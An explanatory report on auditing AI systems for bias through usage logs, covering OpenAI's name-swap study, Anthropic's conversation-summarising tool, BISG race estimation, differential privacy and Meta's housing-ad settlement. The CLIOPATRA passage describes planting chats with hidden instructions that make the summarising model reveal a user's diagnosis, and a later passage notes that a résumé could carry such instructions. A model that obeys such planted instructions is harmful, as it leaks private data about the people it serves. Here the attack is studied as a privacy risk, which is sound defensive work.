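Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can keep a model's weights secret during an audit, but somebody still has to supply the test cases. Usage logs show what people asked a model and how it answered, so they can reveal biases that no auditor thought to test for. But they contain a lot of private information and rarely record each person's demographic group.

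### Biases that depend on the exact request

A small change in a prompt's wording can make a bias appear or disappear. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel et al., 2024), a study from OpenAI, describes a request for 5 projects for "ECE", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's mix of teaching and engineering projects varied with the user's name. When the researchers replaced "5" with "some", the difference disappeared, so an auditor who used the second wording would have missed it.

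In the hiring case, the logs would show how the model treated real career breaks, foreign degrees and unusual job titles, which an auditor's templates may leave out. The résumés in those logs might also mention an illness or a former employer's confidential project. A developer's general logs are more sensitive, because some users discuss a divorce or a bankruptcy, and others try to get around the model's safeguards.

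To compare groups, the auditor also has to know which group each person belongs to. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity. Those members chose to answer, so they may not resemble the rest.

### OpenAI's study of users' names

Eloundou and colleagues worked around the lack of group data by choosing the names themselves. They took 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had sent up to 9 January 2024, with personal details removed, and had six models answer them as if the user had a different first name. They used only the first message of each chat, because a user's later messages depend on the earlier replies.

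A language model then compared pairs of answers. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, without knowing which answer had gone to which name. Chance alone produces some of these pairs. If a model suggests teaching half the time and engineering half the time to everyone, a quarter of pairs will fit the stereotype and a quarter will reverse it. The researchers therefore measured

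net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

The net rate for gender was below 0.1% across random prompts. The judging model also sorted about a third of the prompts into 66 common tasks, and writing stories produced the most bias. GPT-3.5-turbo's rate on that task was above 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality.

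Human raters judged answers to prompts from two public chat collections, and their ratings agreed closely with the model's on gender but less well on race. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the study on the private prompts, though the paper explains how to run similar tests through the company's public interface.

Like any test that changes only the name, this one would miss a model that gives worse answers to prompts written in a style common in one group. To detect that, an auditor would need to know which groups the users actually belong to.

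### Anthropic's tool for outside researchers

Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, lets researchers study conversations without reading them. A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of advice the user wanted, and Claude answers it for every conversation in a sample. Software groups similar answers and drops any group with too few conversations or users. Claude then writes a short description of each remaining group, and the researcher sees only the descriptions and counts.

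Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes letting teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies, each using about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not otherwise control what the teams published. Its staff read every group description before release. They redacted or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the descriptions in each study and told the researchers why, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

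The three studies covered how people divide work with Claude, how users feel while using it, and how much time it saves programmers. None was about discrimination. The pilot also excluded business customers and anyone using the API, so it would have missed most automated résumé screening.

The tool would need some changes before an auditor could rely on it to measure bias. Because nobody reads the conversations, a badly worded question can produce misleading groups without anyone noticing. Some questions that worked when the teams tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chats, failed on Claude's own data. If a question asks for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will find one even when it did nothing wrong. Anthropic therefore warns against using the descriptions to measure how common a problem is, and recommends questions with fixed answers instead.

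Fixed answers would suit a hiring audit, since the model's decision is already "yes" or "no". Rare behaviour would still be hard to compare between groups. In Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations, which would be about five in a sample of 250,000.

### Whether the summaries can leak

Before publishing the pilot's data, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified nobody, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

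Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had more success in *CLIOPATRA*, where they attacked a copy of the system that they ran themselves. Their hypothetical attacker knows a user's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn the diagnosis. The attacker plants chats that mention the same details, so that the software groups them with the user's chat. Hidden instructions in the planted chats tell the summarising model to reveal the diagnosis. The attack recovered the diagnosis from up to 65% of the target chats, which the researchers had invented, and was almost always right when it named a disease. A model meant to check the summaries for private details missed major leaks.

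Anthropic considers the attack impractical because it announces a study's dates only afterwards and the planted chats would have to be picked in random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious users already send Claude millions of chats. They want mathematical guarantees instead of several safeguards that might all fail. *Clio* (2024), the original paper on the tool, also acknowledges this risk.

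Random sampling seems to be a strong defence. Suppose a study samples one chat in 1,000 and drops groups smaller than 50. An attacker would have to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's chat would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected. An audit of one employer would lose this protection if it covered every applicant, and an applicant could easily hide instructions in a résumé. The auditor can avoid the problem by counting decisions instead of asking for written summaries.

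### Estimating race without recording it

Companies that don't know their users' race often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines US census figures on surnames and places:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and a Black American is three times as likely as a White American to live in a particular area. Someone with that surname in that area then has a 75% probability of being Black.

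LinkedIn uses these probabilities as weights. Someone with a 75% probability of being Black counts as three quarters of a person in the Black group's average. This avoids assigning anyone a race, but it can make a real gap look smaller. Suppose 500 applicants each have an 80% probability of being Black, another 500 each have a 20% probability, and all of them are either Black or White. If the employer approves 20% of Black applicants and 30% of White ones, wherever they live, the weighted averages come to 23.2% and 26.8%, a gap of 3.6 points instead of the actual 10.

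Osoba and colleagues list such errors among BISG's known limitations. They also tried correcting the results using data from members who had stated their race, but found it hard to estimate the size of a gap accurately.

LinkedIn's system splits the work between a fairness team and the product team whose software it is testing:

1. The fairness team calculates the probabilities when it needs them. It also uses the race that some members have reported, after randomly changing some of their answers.
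2. Both teams encrypt the member IDs with their own keys. The result is the same whichever key comes first, so they can match their records without showing each other the IDs.
3. The product team encrypts each member's test result. The fairness team multiplies these results by the probabilities and adds them up without decrypting them.
4. The product team decrypts only the totals, and both teams delete the individual data.

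With six racial categories, step 1 keeps a member's true answer with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 5), where a smaller ε means more privacy. If e^ε were 5, step 1 would keep the true answer 50% of the time and replace it with each of the five other categories 10% of the time. Anyone who saw the resulting record could not be sure what the member had said.

*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) described an earlier version of LinkedIn's system, but its demonstrations left out the encrypted calculation. LinkedIn now uses the full system and has measured two of its ranking systems with it, which is good evidence that the method is practical for a large company. However, both teams work for LinkedIn, so the encryption protects members from curious employees but doesn't give outsiders a reason to trust the totals. PrivFair used a similar kind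 of secure computation between an auditor and a company.

### What noise does to small groups

Even totals can reveal something about individuals if an auditor asks for enough of them. Differential privacy limits this by adding noise, so that a published result barely depends on any one person's data. Formally, for any possible result,

P(result with your data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your data)

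A common way to protect privacy in counts is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. If one person can change the count by at most 1, noise of scale *b* gives ε = 1/*b*. With a scale of 10, ε is 0.1, so one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 10, or about 14 people. Suppose the employer publishes the number of approved applicants in each group with this noise, and the exact size of each group. If the true approval rate is 30%, the typical errors are:

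| Group size | Error from the privacy noise | Ordinary sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points | 4.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.14 points | 0.46 points |

The noise hardly matters in the largest group, but it could easily hide a 9-point gap in the smallest. For a group of 60 disabled applicants, the typical error would be about 24 points. The noise therefore reduces accuracy most for the groups that are already hardest to audit.

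Noise of scale 1 would cut the error in a group of 100 to 1.4 points, but would weaken the guarantee from a factor of about 1.1 to about 2.7. Repeated questions also weaken it. If a company published 100 such counts about the same people, each with ε = 0.1, the combined ε could reach 10, which gives almost no protection. For small groups, it seems better to let an auditor bound by a contract see the exact counts and add noise only to the published report.

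### Meta's settlement over housing advertisements

Meta has had to use noisy estimates of race to show that it is complying with a legal settlement. In June 2022 the US government accused the company of using algorithms that discriminated in choosing who saw housing advertisements. Meta settled within days, paid the maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a system to reduce the disparities, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

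The system compares the people who see an advertisement with those who could have seen it. For each advertisement, Meta calculates

variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the ad's views|

The sum runs over the groups, and the eligible audience is weighted by how many advertisements its members usually see. If the eligible audience is half men and half women but men account for 40% of the views, the variance is 10%. Meta's software then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring each group's share of the views closer to its share of the eligible audience.

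The settlement requires an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse. Meta proposed and pays the firm, with the government's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024 and reports that Meta met every target:

| Share of ads with a variance of | 300 or more views: target | Reported | Over 1,000 views: target | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
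| 10% or less, by sex | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5% or less, by sex | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10% or less, by estimated race | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5% or less, by estimated race | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Even while Meta was complying, 36.0% of the advertisements with at least 300 views had a racial variance above 5%. This was an improvement on the 41.2% in an earlier report from Guidehouse.

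Guidehouse recalculated all eight figures and matched Meta's exactly. But it worked from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement, so the match mostly shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, not that the totals were right.

To test the software, Guidehouse made up users and advertisements and had Meta process them 30 times. Because of the privacy noise, one advertisement's variance was 3.12% in one run and 14.07% in another, although the underlying views were identical, so the same advertisement could have passed the 5% test or failed the 10% one. Across all the advertisements, the average variance was 6.37% with noise and 6.41% without. Noise like this is acceptable for judging the whole system but could be badly misleading about a single advertiser.

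### Testing Meta's system from outside

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system with ordinary advertising accounts. They used North Carolina voter records to build audiences of known race and ran the same advertisements with and without Meta's correction. The correction reduced the variance, but it raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

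They also criticise what the settlement measures. It counts views, so Meta could improve the figures by showing an advertisement to the same women again. An advertisement with 1,000 views counts as much as one with a million. Meta could also meet the targets by showing fewer housing advertisements to the group that had been seeing more of them, which would help nobody. Guidehouse's job was to check compliance with the agreed measure, so it could not have caught these problems by checking the totals more carefully.

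Imana and colleagues say that Meta did not disclose the strength of its privacy noise in its public documentation or to the reviewer. But Guidehouse reports that the compliance agreement defines the noise settings, so the reviewer may have known them. Outside researchers still need to know the noise strength to tell whether a difference between their results and Meta's comes from noise or from a mistake.

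### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A copyright case has forced OpenAI to disclose much more detailed records. The New York Times and other plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT conversations to see whether the model had reproduced their work, and in November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI had randomly sampled them from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

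OpenAI proposed searching the conversations itself and handing over only the relevant ones. Wang refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026 (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). Wang held that OpenAI had not shown a risk to users' privacy, given the removal of identifying details and a protective order (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). Some access is limited to the plaintiffs' lawyers (Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*). In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's answers (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

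These orders show that a court can treat supervised disclosure as safe enough even when the company objects. The conversations may still not be anonymous, because people can identify themselves through what they write. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* still calls the demand an invasion of its users' privacy.

Wang refused to let the company pick the conversations, which makes a flattering sample harder to produce. A bias auditor would benefit from the same rule, but the company would have to attach each person's stated or estimated group to the record before deleting the names. The auditor also lacks a litigant's power to demand the data, although approved researchers can get some platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act.

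### Asking people for their chats

People can also agree to share their conversations and state their own race and sex, which makes estimates like BISG unnecessary. Anthropic already tells participants in its research interviews that it may share their answers with outside researchers, depending on the choices they make. Those interviews are about AI, but a similar consent form could cover ordinary chats.

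The main weakness is that people choose whether to donate. WildChat's public conversations lean towards casual and creative use, and LinkedIn found its self-reported race data too unrepresentative to use alone. In the hiring case, rejected applicants might be keener than successful ones to have the decision checked. The employer could reduce this problem by asking every applicant for consent before the model decides, and by telling the auditor how many successful and how many rejected applicants refused.

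### Privacy reasons and security reasons

Chat logs mainly pose risks to the people in them. The remedies are to obtain consent, delete identifying details and limit who may read the logs. Two kinds of content also raise security concerns.

Some chats show how a user got around a model's safeguards. In its pilot, Anthropic withheld these methods from the researchers but shared most of what the tool found about other misuse. Its changes to the data affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study, so the need to protect these methods was a reason to remove a small part of the data, not to refuse access.

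A rival could also use long, detailed answers for distillation, the concern behind Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The 20 million ChatGPT conversations are comparable in number to the exchanges in the largest distillation campaigns Anthropic has alleged. If leaked, they would be valuable training data, though conversations from 2024 or earlier would teach a rival little about today's best models.

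A hiring log with one-word answers raises neither concern. A developer that withholds such a log should give privacy as its reason and say which safeguards would be enough for it to share the log.

### Checking a company's own totals

An outsider needs evidence that the records are complete, that the labels are right and that the published totals came from those records. The company should commit to the full log before the auditor chooses the questions, so that it can't drop awkward records afterwards. It could then run an agreed program on the log in an enclave to provide evidence that the totals came from those records.

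Neither step would catch a log that was false from the start. To detect this, the auditor could contact a random sample of applicants and compare their résumés and outcomes with the employer's records. If the employer had falsified 3% of the records, checking 100 would expose at least one false record about 95% of the time. The auditor should also check whether the log omits any applicants, perhaps by submitting a few test applications.

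To check the labels, someone usually has to read a sample of the chats. A model that mislabels 3% of conversations does little harm if its mistakes are spread evenly, but if they all fall on one of two equally large groups, that group's error rate is 6%, which could create or hide a gap of up to 6 points. To measure a difference in error rates to within about 1 point, the auditor would have to read roughly 2,000 chats from each group. The reading would take a few weeks in a supervised room, with consent from the users or an order like the one in the New York Times case.

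Auditors of hiring decisions can skip most of that reading because the decisions need no interpretation. The employer also has the applicants' contact details, so it can ask them for consent and for their race and sex. The developer would mainly need to confirm which model produced the outputs.
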